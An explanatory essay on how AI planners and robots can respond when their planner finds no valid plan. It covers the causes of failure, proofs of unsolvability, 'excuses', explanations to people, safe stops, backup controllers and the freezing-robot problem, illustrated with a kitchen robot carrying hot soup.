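# What an AI planner should do when it finds no valid plan: do nothing, switch to a fallback goal, or hand control to a human

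## What it means for a planner to find no plan

A planner is the component of an AI system that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field of automated planning to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. Shakey used its planner to move between locations, unblock doors and push objects into place. Planners now run inside household robots, driverless cars and software agents, some of which use a language model to plan.

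Sometimes the planner finds no such sequence. The system is still switched on, perhaps standing in a corridor or holding something, and it will behave in some way even if nobody has decided how it should. It can do nothing, pursue a different goal that people approved beforehand, or pass control to a human. The sensible choice depends largely on why the planner failed and who else is around.

Early planning research offers little guidance on what it means when a planner finds no plan. Its test problems were mostly puzzles with known solutions, so when a planner found none, researchers assumed there was a bug in the planner or the problem description. Once planners ran machines outside the laboratory, hardware faults and other people's intentions could leave even a correctly described task with no solution.

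### States, actions and valid plans

Aiello and Georgievski explain the basic terms with the example of a person who wants to be outside a one-door house with the keys. A state describes the situation at one moment. Each state in the example consists of three yes-or-no facts (whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked), so there are eight possible states. An action turns one state into another and has preconditions, such as having the keys to open the locked door. The goal is a condition that only some states meet. If the person starts inside without the keys and the door is locked, the sequence "get keys, open door, leave" reaches the goal.

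*Planning Task Shielding* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which a planning task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of facts that can hold, A the set of actions, I the facts that hold at the start, and G the facts that must hold at the end. An action a is applicable in a state s only if all its preconditions hold there, PRE(a) ⊆ s, and applying it adds some facts and deletes others. Γ(I, π) is the state reached by carrying out the action sequence π from the start, and π is a plan when G ⊆ Γ(I, π). The task is unsolvable when it has no plan.

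A constraint rules out certain actions or states even when they would help. Suppose the householder in the example adds the constraint that the door must never stand open while the house is empty. The person can leave only through an open door, so just after they leave, the house is empty and the door is open. No allowed sequence of actions now reaches the goal, although the house has not changed and anyone could still walk out of it.

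A valid plan is a sequence of allowed actions that, according to the system's model, reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. A planning failure occurs when the planner returns no valid plan. The phrase "according to the system's model" matters because the planner searches a description of the house, not the house itself.

### Four reasons for the same result

From outside, a robot whose planner has failed may simply stand there. At least four different situations can lie behind that.

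A planner may find no plan because the task is impossible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot in a room with two locked doors, where the key to each door lies behind the other. More computing will not help, because something outside the robot's control has to change.

A planner may also find no plan because its model is wrong or incomplete. The same researchers saw this with a household robot from the DESIRE project, whose vision component sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. If the user's goal needed that object, the planner could not find a plan. Their planner also worked under a closed-world assumption, treating any fact missing from the description as false, so it planned as if a cup that the camera missed did not exist. It would correctly conclude that the task was unsolvable given that description, even though the real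 cup on the table made the task solvable.

A third possibility is that a plan exists but the search ran out of time or memory before finding it. In classical planning, the simplest form, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether a plan exists, because the number of states is finite. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where loading a container is one action with 45 million versions. Practical planners therefore stop at some limit.

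A good planner reports which of these outcomes occurred. *Exit Codes*, part of the documentation for the research planner Fast Downward, lists separate codes for a task that is provably unsolvable, a search that ended without a solution, and a search that ran out of memory or time. In *Revise exit status from search*, rpgoldman (2012) asked for such a separation because a program calling the planner could not tell an exhausted search from a software error except by parsing the printed output.

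The planner's printed output has also been misleading. The developer gabi (2026) proposed in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* that the planner should report unsolvability in more of the cases where it is certain. In the discussion that followed, a colleague noted that the message "Completely explored statespace -- no solution" appeared even under settings that can leave part of the space unsearched. Anyone who relied on that message could have given up on a solvable task.

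Finally, another agent may be temporarily in the way. Waiting may well clear a doorway blocked by a person, but it will never help when two keys are locked behind each other's doors. Classical planning assumes that the world changes only through the planner's own actions, so it treats a person pausing in a doorway as permanent and returns the same answer as it would for a wall. Practical software does not necessarily distinguish the two either. Nav2's *ComputePathToPose Action*, part of a navigation package for mobile robots, has separate error codes for a timeout, a goal outside the map, a localisation fault, an occupied goal and the absence of any valid path, but none of them indicates whether the obstacle is likely to move.

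Telling these causes apart takes extra work, such as searching for an "excuse", Göbelbecker and colleagues' term for a small change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable.

### Planning failure and execution failure

In an execution failure, a plan exists but a step goes wrong, such as when the gripper slips or a wheel sticks. Göbelbecker and colleagues consider this the milder problem because the agent can usually notice the fault and plan again from wherever it has ended up. Navigation software often uses one component to compute a path and another to follow it. Nav2's *FollowPath Action* accordingly has its own error codes, including one for a robot that has a path but is not making enough progress along it.

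How often each kind of failure occurs varies a lot with the task. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot had a valid plan in all ten of its real-world tasks but failed to complete four because it misrecognised things or drifted from its intended position. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 45 percent of the failures in a tool-hanging task were planning refusals, in which the planner returned nothing feasible. In most of those, it had rejected every candidate grasp. The share was 18 percent for inserting a USB-C plug. These few tasks are weak evidence about rates in a home or a warehouse, but they suggest that planning failure can be common and that it isn't the main problem in every task.

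Execution failures and planning failures are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because one can lead to the other. A robot that drops a key down a drain has suffered an execution failure, but its planner may then find no plan from the new state, which is a planning failure. Sometimes an execution failure does not lead to a planning failure when it should. In *Global planner behavior upon planning failure*, gavran (2016), a user of the Robot Operating System, described a simulated robot stuck in a loop in which the planner kept producing paths indefinitely and the robot could not follow them. Another user attributed the excess planning attempts to a bug and supplied a fix. A default that triggers only when the planner finds no plan would never run during such a loop.

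The robotics literature uses "planning error" and "planning failure" differently. In *Guardian* (2025), a planning error is an incorrect division of a task into steps. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, use "planning failure" for a robot that puts a puzzle piece in the wrong slot. In both usages, the robot has a bad plan rather than no plan.

### Three defaults and what each assumes

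A default action is what designers set the system in advance to do when planning fails. The simplest is the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step and can be repeated as many times as needed. It is suitable only if the present state is safe, meaning that the system can stay in it indefinitely without causing harm. The system can instead switch to a fallback goal, which is approved in advance and replaces the original goal when no plan reaches it. This is suitable only if a lesser result is acceptable to the people concerned. In a handover, the system passes control or a decision to a human, along with the information needed to take it up. This is suitable only if a human is available and able to do so.

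All three assumptions can be false, and the one behind doing nothing is the easiest to overlook. Even if the machine does nothing, its surroundings may keep changing, so a state that was safe when the planner failed may not be safe a minute later.

If designers don't decide what a planner should do when it finds no valid plan, the system's default behavior determines what happens. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026), which tests planners on household tasks, labels some failures that a designer probably wouldn't choose as a policy. One planner stopped before taking any action because it had no usable guess about the goal. Another label covers objects that never reached their place, in some cases because the robot was still holding them at the end. A third covers planners that kept searching after the evidence indicated that they should abandon the subgoal.

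The consequences also differ greatly. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) notes that a household robot's failures range from getting stuck at a doorway to damaging property or endangering people. It adds that most earlier work focused on preventing failures or recovering from them, with little attention to how an unavoidable failure affects the robot's surroundings.

### Why shared work makes the choice harder

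A robot alone in a storeroom usually causes little trouble when it fails to find a plan. But if someone is working beside it or depending on it, that person has to respond when it stops, often without knowing why it stopped.

One response is to wait. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe lists failures by software agents piloting simulated helicopters in military exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the initial orders had assigned nobody to scout, so the whole company stopped at the holding point and stayed there. Each pilot's decision to wait was reasonable on its own, but the pilots had no rule for when to stop waiting.

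People also wait, at least for a while. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 participants assemble puzzles with a robot and told them to wait until it announced their turn. In some rounds, the robot froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. Whether it then apologised, with or without an explanation, or stayed silent made no significant difference to participants' trust. The same kind of acknowledgement clearly helped after a failed grasp or a misplaced piece. Because the robot spoke only after the pause, the experiment doesn't show how an explanation would affect someone who is still waiting.

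Other people have to work around a robot that stops. Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for *Walking with Robots* (2026). In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. They stop too, unable to tell whether it is yielding to them or stuck. After a few seconds they walk around it, and it sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, who have to hurry out of the way. In another clip, a robot gets stuck among passengers leaving a plane, and they have to walk around it until a supervisor drives it away.

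The person may also go on believing that the planner is handling the task. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) analyses this problem using the example of one driver leading another home. If the leader realises that he does not know where the follower lives, he must give up the goal of leading him there. If the two have only individual intentions, nothing stops the leader from speeding away and leaving the follower puzzled. The paper proposes that a team member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible takes on a new commitment to make that known to the team. For simplicity, the theory assumes that this communication is always possible. Even so, it counts against any silent default, since a partner who has heard nothing will reasonably carry on as before.

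### A robot with the only large pot

A robot in a shared kitchen could face all these difficulties at once. It is holding the only large pot, which is full of hot soup, and has been told to carry the soup to the dining table, where people are expecting it. It may drive around the kitchen, set the pot down on a clear surface, speak and wait. It may not push people or furniture aside or tilt the pot. It finds the door to the dining room blocked, and its planner returns no valid plan. Meanwhile, a person at the stove needs the pot for the next dish.

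The pot is a held resource, meaning others cannot use it while the robot has it. The floor under the robot is also a held resource, and so is the cook's attention if the robot asks for help.

Any of the four causes could explain the failure. The door may be locked, with nobody in the building able to open it. A half-open door may have looked closed on camera. The planner may have run out of time before finding a way round through the hallway. Or somebody with a tray may have stopped in the doorway and be about to move on. It is just as unclear whether the defaults would work, since the robot may not be able to stand there safely with several litres of hot soup, soup left on the counter may not be good enough for the people at the table, and a cook with both hands busy may not be able to take over.

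## Finding out why there is no plan

What the robot in the kitchen should do depends on why it found no plan. If somebody with a tray has stopped in the doorway, it should wait a few seconds. If a half-open door looks closed on camera, it should move and look again. If the planner ran out of time, it should search for longer, provided it can stand there safely. It needs to ask someone to unlock the door or settle for a different goal only if the door is actually locked. If it misjudges the cause, it could keep the cook waiting for the pot while it stands at a locked door, or call the cook over when the doorway is about to clear.

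### Looking again

The easiest checks are of the robot's map of the room. A second look from another angle may show that the robot misread a door, and watching the doorway for a few seconds may show that the obstacle is moving. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, by Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, describes a robot called Dora whose mapping software removes transient obstacles after repeated scans. Once the map has changed, the same planner may find a plan.

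These checks can also mislead. A second picture from the same spot may lead to the same mistake as the first, and a person who has stood still for ten seconds may still be about to leave. It helps if the robot can recognise what is in the way, because a person, unlike a sofa, will usually move.

### Proving that no plan exists

If the robot has looked again and the planner still returns no plan, it then matters whether the planner has shown that no plan exists or has merely failed to find one.

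In classical planning, an exhaustive search settles this in principle, but a bug in the planner could make its answer wrong. Some planners therefore produce a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, build theirs around an invariant, a condition that stays true whatever the system does. The proof has three parts:

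- the condition holds at the start;
- no action leads from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't;
- it holds in no goal state.

In the one-door house, for example, the rule is that the door must never stand open while the house is empty, and the invariant is "the person is inside". The invariant holds at the start, the rule forbids the only action that would make it false, and the goal is to be outside. A checker can confirm these three facts without repeating the planner's search.

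Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is its own certificate, because a checker can carry out the steps, whereas a proof that no plan exists may be exponentially long in the size of the task. Their method covers tasks in which actions take time and can overlap, such as mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, where the agent may have too few matches. The method translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and a model checker then searches for a way to the goal. If there is none, a certificate checker confirms the result. Both the translation and the certificate checker have machine-checked correctness proofs. The user still has to trust the program that turns general action templates into specific actions, and the method handles only whole-number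 quantities.

Language models are much weaker at this. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), they recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable cases.

To find a path for a robot's body, many motion planners sample possible positions and connect those that are free of collisions. Given enough time, such a planner will find a path if one exists. If none exists, *Motion Planning (In)feasibility Detection using a Prior Roadmap* (2023) explains, the planner has no way to determine when to stop, so a timeout doesn't prove that there is no path. The review *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) describes a compromise in which a planner that has been unable to add a new sample for some time estimates the probability that no path exists. Planners that sample in a fixed pattern can provide slightly more information. According to *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility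 Proofs* (2024), when they find nothing, either there is no path or the only path runs through a narrow passage. For a robot with a wide pot in front of a half-open door, this doesn't settle whether a path exists.

*An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes a method that returns either a path or a certificate that no path exists. To produce the certificate, the method divides the robot's possible positions into free regions and shows that obstacles separate the start from the goal. This kind of result can help a robot work out which obstacle to move.

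All these proofs are about the model, so even a correct proof cannot rule out an error in the model, such as the cup that the camera missed.

### What counts as an excuse

An excuse is meant to show how to fix the problem, which even a correct proof that no plan exists doesn't do. Göbelbecker and colleagues note that one could make an unsolvable task solvable by changing its goal, its actions or its starting situation. They reject weakening the goal, because ignoring part of the task explains nothing, and they leave the actions alone because there are too many ways to change them. They therefore define an excuse as a change to the starting situation, which may include adding objects. The change may not delete objects or alter any fact that could contribute to the goal, because otherwise starting at the destination would count as an excuse for any failed journey.

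Let C be the set of objects in the task, s₀ the initial state and s* the goal. An excuse is a pair ⟨C′, s′⟩ with C ⊆ C′, such that the task is solvable from s′ and no fact that differs between s₀ and s′ can contribute to s*.

Their example with two locked doors shows why some excuses are better than others. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach room 1 through door 1. Key 1, which opens that door, is in room 2, behind door 2. Key 2 is in room 1.

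An excuse is *acceptable* if no part of it would be enough alone. Moving both keys into room 0 would make the task solvable, but this excuse isn't acceptable because moving either key would be enough. With key 1 the robot can open door 1 directly, and with key 2 it can open door 2, collect key 1 and come back.

An acceptable excuse is *good* if no better excuse explains it. One excuse explains another if the first change would let the robot make the second itself. For example, "if door 1 were unlocked" is acceptable, but Göbelbecker and colleagues find it unsatisfactory because the robot could unlock the door itself if key 1 were in room 0. Tracing excuses back this way usually ends at a static fact, one that no action can change.

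In this example, the explanations are circular. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could fetch key 1, enter room 1 and pick up key 2. If it already had key 2, it could unlock door 2. Each excuse explains the other, and the researchers count both as good. An unlocked door 1 seems to belong to the same circle, because the robot could go through it, take key 2 and unlock door 2. The definition may therefore separate these excuses less clearly than the paper suggests.

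A *perfect* excuse is a good one with the lowest cost. The designer gives each kind of change a cost, and the cost of an excuse is the sum of the costs of its changes. These costs are only estimates, since the robot can't make the changes itself.

### Finding an excuse with an ordinary planner

Göbelbecker and colleagues find excuses by adding special actions to the task, each of which changes a fact about the starting situation or brings in a spare object. They also add a fact called *started*, which is false at first. The special actions require it to be false, and every ordinary action makes it true, so the planner can use special actions only before its first ordinary action.

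An ordinary planner can now solve the altered task. For the locked rooms, it might return "put key 1 in the robot's hand, unlock door 1, enter room 1". The part before the first ordinary action, "unlock door 1", is the excuse. It means that the robot could have reached room 1 if it had been holding key 1.

The special actions must have a high cost, or the planner would change facts just to shorten the plan. The method therefore multiplies their cost by an upper bound on the plan's length, so that an unnecessary change always adds more cost than it saves. The lowest-cost plan then always yields an acceptable excuse, and a perfect one if it changes only static facts. In other cases, the method makes the excuse a new goal and looks for an excuse for that. It repeats this until it finds no further excuse or returns to one it has already seen. If it returns to an earlier excuse, it picks the lowest-cost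 excuse in that cycle, although a good excuse with a lower cost may exist outside it.

Deciding whether any excuse exists is as hard as planning, as long as the number of new objects has a polynomial bound. It is no harder because a program could guess a changed starting situation and then use a planner to check whether the task is solvable from there. The guessing step doesn't add difficulty, because within the memory-based complexity classes in question, the ability to guess doesn't let a machine solve more problems.

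Without a bound on new objects, the question is undecidable in DATALOG planning, where actions are templates that apply to any suitable objects. An excuse could then include any number of new objects, arranged as the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A general method for finding excuses could therefore determine whether any given program eventually halts, which no algorithm can do. In practice, the researchers cap the number of new objects at a small constant.

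### How long it takes

To test the method, Göbelbecker and colleagues took solvable tasks from planning competitions and randomly deleted facts or necessary objects. They did this four times, so each version lacked more than the one before. They then compared a fast search, which may return a needlessly costly excuse, with an optimal search, giving each 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory.

The fast search usually took seconds, while the optimal search often timed out. In the three largest delivery tasks, the fast search always finished in under five seconds and the optimal search never finished. The difference in quality was usually small. In the most heavily damaged version of one mid-sized delivery task, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. Storage tasks were harder. The fast search took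 almost 13 minutes on one of them, and neither search found an excuse for any damaged version of the two largest storage tasks.

Further damage made little difference to the fast search but usually slowed the optimal one. The researchers suggest that each missing fact increases the number of acceptable excuses, so finding one stays easy but finding the best becomes much harder.

They also built larger versions of the locked-rooms puzzle, in which a robot has to trace the problem back through a ring of rooms.

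| Rooms | Fast search | Cost of its excuse | Optimal search | Cost of its excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 s | 1 | 0.97 s | 1 |
| 6 | 2.19 s | 2 | 10.69 s | 1 |
| 9 | 14.22 s | 2 | 158.28 s | 1 |
| 12 | 72.65 s | 2 | 1,175.23 s | 1 |
| 13 | 84.45 s | 2 | timed out | – |
| 16 | 821.82 s | 2 | timed out | – |

Göbelbecker and colleagues consider these times reasonable for practical purposes. They probably are for a programmer debugging a task description, but a robot holding hot soup can't spend 14 minutes on a diagnosis. Computers have become faster since 2010, but the search takes 900 times longer with 16 rooms than with 3, so larger problems would soon cancel out the gain. A kitchen robot is unlikely to face a chain of 16 locked doors, but its search for an excuse still needs its own time limit.

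### From an excuse to a request

If the excuse is "there would be a plan if the dining-room door were unlocked", the robot can ask someone to unlock that door. This is much more useful to the cook than "I can't do it", though a good request for help needs more than the missing fact. Giving each change a penalty can make the planner favour changes that people can make. A designer might set a low penalty for unlocking a door, a high one for moving a table and a prohibitive one for moving a wall.

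The best explanation isn't always the best request, though. By the logic of good excuses, the robot in room 0 should ask for key 1 rather than for an unlocked door, but someone already standing at door 1 with a master key would find it easier to open the door. If a fast search returns an excuse that changes more than necessary, the robot could also end up asking for two favours when one would be enough.

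A wrong model produces misleading excuses. If the camera has missed a cup, the excuse may be "there would be a plan if there were a cup on the table", which will puzzle anyone who can see the cup. Göbelbecker and colleagues allow excuses to add objects partly because a robot may lack sensory information about its surroundings. When an excuse adds an object, the robot has good reason to look again before disturbing anyone.

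A missing action is harder to spot. If the programmers forgot to list unlocking as one of the robot's actions, its excuse will be that the door is locked, and it will keep asking people to open doors it could open itself. Someone has to notice the pattern and correct the model. Models can also permit plans that shouldn't exist. *Planning Task Shielding* addresses this by looking for changes that would make a task unsolvable, roughly the reverse of looking for an excuse.

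An excuse doesn't show whether a person or a sofa is blocking the doorway, so the robot should watch to see whether the obstacle moves before it asks someone to clear the doorway.

### Explaining the failure to people

An excuse identifies a change that would help, but it may not tell a person why the task was impossible. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), a user wants one taxi for four people and is offered two. The useful explanation is that, under a new city regulation, the taxi can no longer hold three passengers.

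Their method looks for the first necessary subgoal that the system cannot achieve. An unsolvable task has no plans to take subgoals from, so the method first simplifies the task by leaving out facts until it becomes solvable. For a planetary rover, it might ignore the rocks. It then lists subgoals that every plan for the simplified task must achieve, puts the missing facts back, and tests the subgoals in order. The explanation might be that rocks prevent the rover from reaching a square it has to cross.

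Sreedharan and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred. In one test, about 95 percent of 39 valid responses favoured an explanation built around the unreachable subgoal, with or without one example of a failed plan, over a list of three failed plans. In another, about 75 percent of 60 valid responses favoured an explanation that mentioned the subgoal over one that only showed a failed plan. This second result is weak because two of the three options mentioned the subgoal, so random choices would have given 67 percent. Neither test measured whether people understood the problem better.

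*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to tasks that mix discrete steps with continuous change. Whether such a task has a plan is undecidable in general. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also breaks these tasks into smaller subproblems and notes that the few earlier attempts to explain unsolvability covered only classical planning.

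Sometimes each goal is achievable alone but the combination isn't. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but can't do both of the last two. When a user asks why the task is unsolvable, the paper's system returns the smallest sets of goals that conflict, in this case dinner and the match. The user can also ask how to make the task solvable, and the system then returns the smallest sets of goals the parent could drop, in this case either dinner or the match.

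The researchers gave 131 people a harder version with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. About half asked questions through a language model, and the others chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The first group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but its average score was not significantly higher (20.8 out of a possible 27, against 20.5). Explanations that people find more helpful may therefore do little to help them find a better plan.

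### Explaining a failure and checking the explanation

Hanheide and colleagues built a robot, Dora, that tries to explain its failures and then asks people whether the explanation is right. In the tests, Dora had to find a magazine on an office floor. It plans with assumptions that each have a probability, such as that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room and that the meeting room contains a magazine. When even the best remaining plan is too unlikely to work, Dora declares the task failed.

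Dora then goes back over the actions it carried out and searches for new assumptions that would explain what it observed. For this search it uses a model that would slow down everyday planning because it includes more detail about how actions can fail, such as a movement failing because something is blocking the way. Each explanation must make a specific claim about the world, since "I didn't know where it was" would otherwise explain every unsuccessful search. One explanation was that the magazine was inside a container in the meeting room. Dora then looked for a person and asked whether the room had a container and whether there was a magazine in it.

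In seven runs, the researchers hid the magazine on a shelf to make the search fail. Dora produced an explanation in six, taking up to 76 seconds, and ran out of memory in the other. In two more runs that tested the questioning, it completed all four questions once and stopped after the second the other time.

Many of the explanations were wrong. The magazine was on the shelf in all six runs, but in three of them one of the leading explanations was that it didn't exist. In an earlier run, the magazine was in an office that Dora failed to enter because of a perception error. Dora concluded, plausibly but wrongly, that the magazine must be in a container in the meeting room. In another, Dora mistook something else for the magazine and considered the task a success, so it never looked for an explanation.

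Asking a person could correct some of these mistakes, if the person knows the answer. But Dora cannot plan how to check that an object doesn't exist, so it could not test the explanation it gave in those three runs.

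## Doing nothing, and when that is safe

When the kitchen robot's planner finds no route to the dining table, the robot can stand still and keep holding the pot. This no-op needs no further search, people nearby can predict it, and it adds no movement that the planner hasn't checked. If the planner failed because its model of the kitchen is wrong, a new movement based on the same model could make things worse. If someone is just passing through the doorway, waiting a few seconds will solve the problem.

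Doing nothing is safe only if the robot is already in a safe state, nothing around it is moving towards harm, and nobody is relying on its next step. An arm parked above an empty bench with its brakes on meets all three conditions. An aircraft in flight cannot stay where it is. A robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed may hold its position for an hour, but the patient may start to slip, and the nurse is counting on it to finish the lift. The robot with the soup is in between, since it can probably stand there for a while, but the cook needs the pot.

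Designers have to decide what "doing nothing" means for each machine. For a wheeled robot, it means zero speed. An arm holding a load has to keep its motors or brakes working, because cutting the power could drop the load. A moving machine has to brake first, and braking is a movement that also needs checking. Fridovich-Keil (2018) notes in *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* that many motion planners avoid the issue by assuming, for instance, that the robot can stop instantly and that stopping is safe.

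*Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) requires a small drone to have a collision-free manoeuvre that ends in a stationary hover, because the drone can land vertically from there. It must still land to reach a safe state, since its battery will run down.

Stopping can also be safe for one robot but unsafe for several. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on emergency evacuations, says the industry default is for a robot to stop when it detects a crowd. If several robots do this in a narrow corridor, they obstruct people trying to get out. Even if they pull over to the wall, they still narrow the corridor unless there is a recess to pull into.

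### Keeping a safe stop in reserve

A robot can make sure that it is always able to stop safely by never starting a movement until it has checked how that movement could end in a safe state. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the cycle for a self-driving car:

1. The car starts in a safe state with a checked fail-safe continuation, meaning a sequence of movements that ends in a safe state.
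2. While the car carries out its current plan, the planner proposes the next stretch and attaches a new continuation to the end of it.
3. A checker compares the stretch and its continuation with every position that other road users could reach in that time.
4. If there is no overlap, the car adopts the new plan. If the planner finds nothing that passes, the car carries out the continuation it already holds.

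The kitchen robot could follow the same rule. Before leaving the stove, it would need a checked route to a clear surface where it could put the pot down. If its planner failed halfway across the room, it would go to that surface instead of stopping there with the hot soup.

The continuation can take the car onto the shoulder rather than simply stop it, as in a highway test in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* by Pek, Koschi and Althoff. Their checker sits between the planner and the car's controls, so engineers can change the planner without recertifying it. The car also keeps its last checked continuation in redundant memory, and can carry it out even if the computer that produces new ones breaks down.

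*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that this kind of method works. Let S(t) be the set of states that satisfy all constraints at time t. The backup set C(t) lies inside S(t), and a simple controller keeps the system in C once it is there. A candidate trajectory follows the planner's proposal until a switching time tₛ, then follows a backup trajectory that reaches C within a further T_B seconds. The candidate is valid if it stays in S from now until tₛ + T_B. After that, the simple controller keeps the system in C, so checking a few seconds of the trajectory is enough to show that it satisfies the constraints for all future time.

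If the robot starts with a valid trajectory, it will always have one, however often the planner fails. This follows by induction. At each planning step, the robot either finds a new valid trajectory and adopts it, or finds none and keeps the old one, which is still valid.

This can take little computation, because the method searches over a single number, the switching time. In a test with aircraft flying in formation around forbidden zones, Agrawal and Panagou obtained nearly optimal trajectories in 1 percent of the time a standard optimiser took.

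Such methods are sometimes more cautious than necessary. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these methods often test whether the backup would work, not whether the original plan would stay safe. Suppose a robot could drive through a narrow gap but couldn't stop safely inside it. Model predictive shielding checks only whether switching to the backup at the next update would be safe, so it may refuse to let the robot enter. Agrawal and Panagou's method also tries later switching times, so it may find that the robot can stop safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that this method leaves the planner's command unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does.

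### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, applies a similar idea to controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers identify a region of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and the monitor switches to that controller when the system gets close to the region's edge.

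*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the switching rule using a function V(x), which is zero or more for every state x in the certified region. The complex controller stays in charge while V(x) is at least the safety margin δ, and the backup takes over when V(x) falls below δ.

The simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. In the kitchen, the complex controller might steer around chairs and people, while the simple one can only brake smoothly and keep the pot level, which makes it much easier to verify.

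Simplex doesn't by itself handle planning failure, because its monitor checks the state of the system. If the planner returns nothing while the robot is well inside its safe region, the monitor doesn't trigger a switch. The designer has to make planning failure a separate trigger, or rely on the robot to stand still without that trigger.

Recent work tries to reduce unnecessary switching and extend what the monitor protects. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), how well the switching rule works depends on how engineers describe the region from which the simple controller can recover. If they underestimate its size, the system will switch too early. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safe and learned components cooperate in perception, whereas an earlier variant allowed only limited communication between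 controllers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems check for collisions and other immediate dangers but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission, so a robot could avoid every chair and still end up with no route to the table.

### How the guarantee can fail

The induction assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, but it may not be in one when the danger appears. Zheng and colleagues define an "inevitable failure set" as the states from which no action can avoid failure. If a car detects a hazard only after entering this set, no backup can save it. The car must also finish each check on time.

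The model also has to be accurate. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road where neither the main controller nor the safety layer accounts for the ice. Both would underestimate the stopping distance, so a dangerous plan would pass the check. In the kitchen, the counter that the robot's fail-safe continuation treats as clear might have a glass bowl on it that the camera missed.

The third assumption is that other people stay within certain limits. In their tests, Pek and colleagues assumed that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s². They also assumed that vehicles don't reverse in their lane or move into a lane of oncoming traffic. If a driver violates one of these assumptions, the method drops it for that driver, but the continuation the car already holds may depend on it. A pedestrian who suddenly starts to run can easily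 exceed 0.6 m/s². *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* therefore claims only "legal safety", meaning that the car will not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

People the sensors can't see are another difficulty. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a truck or an SUV hid another road user from a driverless Waymo car. The paper's planner keeps track of where hidden road users could be, but it still relies on the car correctly detecting everything in its line of sight.

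Some systems can replace these assumptions with better information. In *R3R* (2025), robots broadcast the trajectories they have committed to, so each can check a new plan against what the others will do. For a robot arm working beside a person, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces an assumed maximum speed for each body part with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a range likely to contain the person's true position. This range can be much smaller than the worst-case range, but the person will occasionally be outside it.

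Designers could instead make the robot stay clear of every place that anyone might reach, but Pek and colleagues warn that over long periods these areas can grow until they block the whole road.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named the result of such caution the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People still walk past the robot, which shows that there is usually a way through.

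Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that predicting each person's movements more accurately isn't enough to solve this problem. Suppose a robot predicts exactly where two people walking shoulder to shoulder are heading, but plans as if they won't react to it. It will find no gap between them, although they would move apart to let it through. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman proposes that the planner should account for people making room for the robot too.

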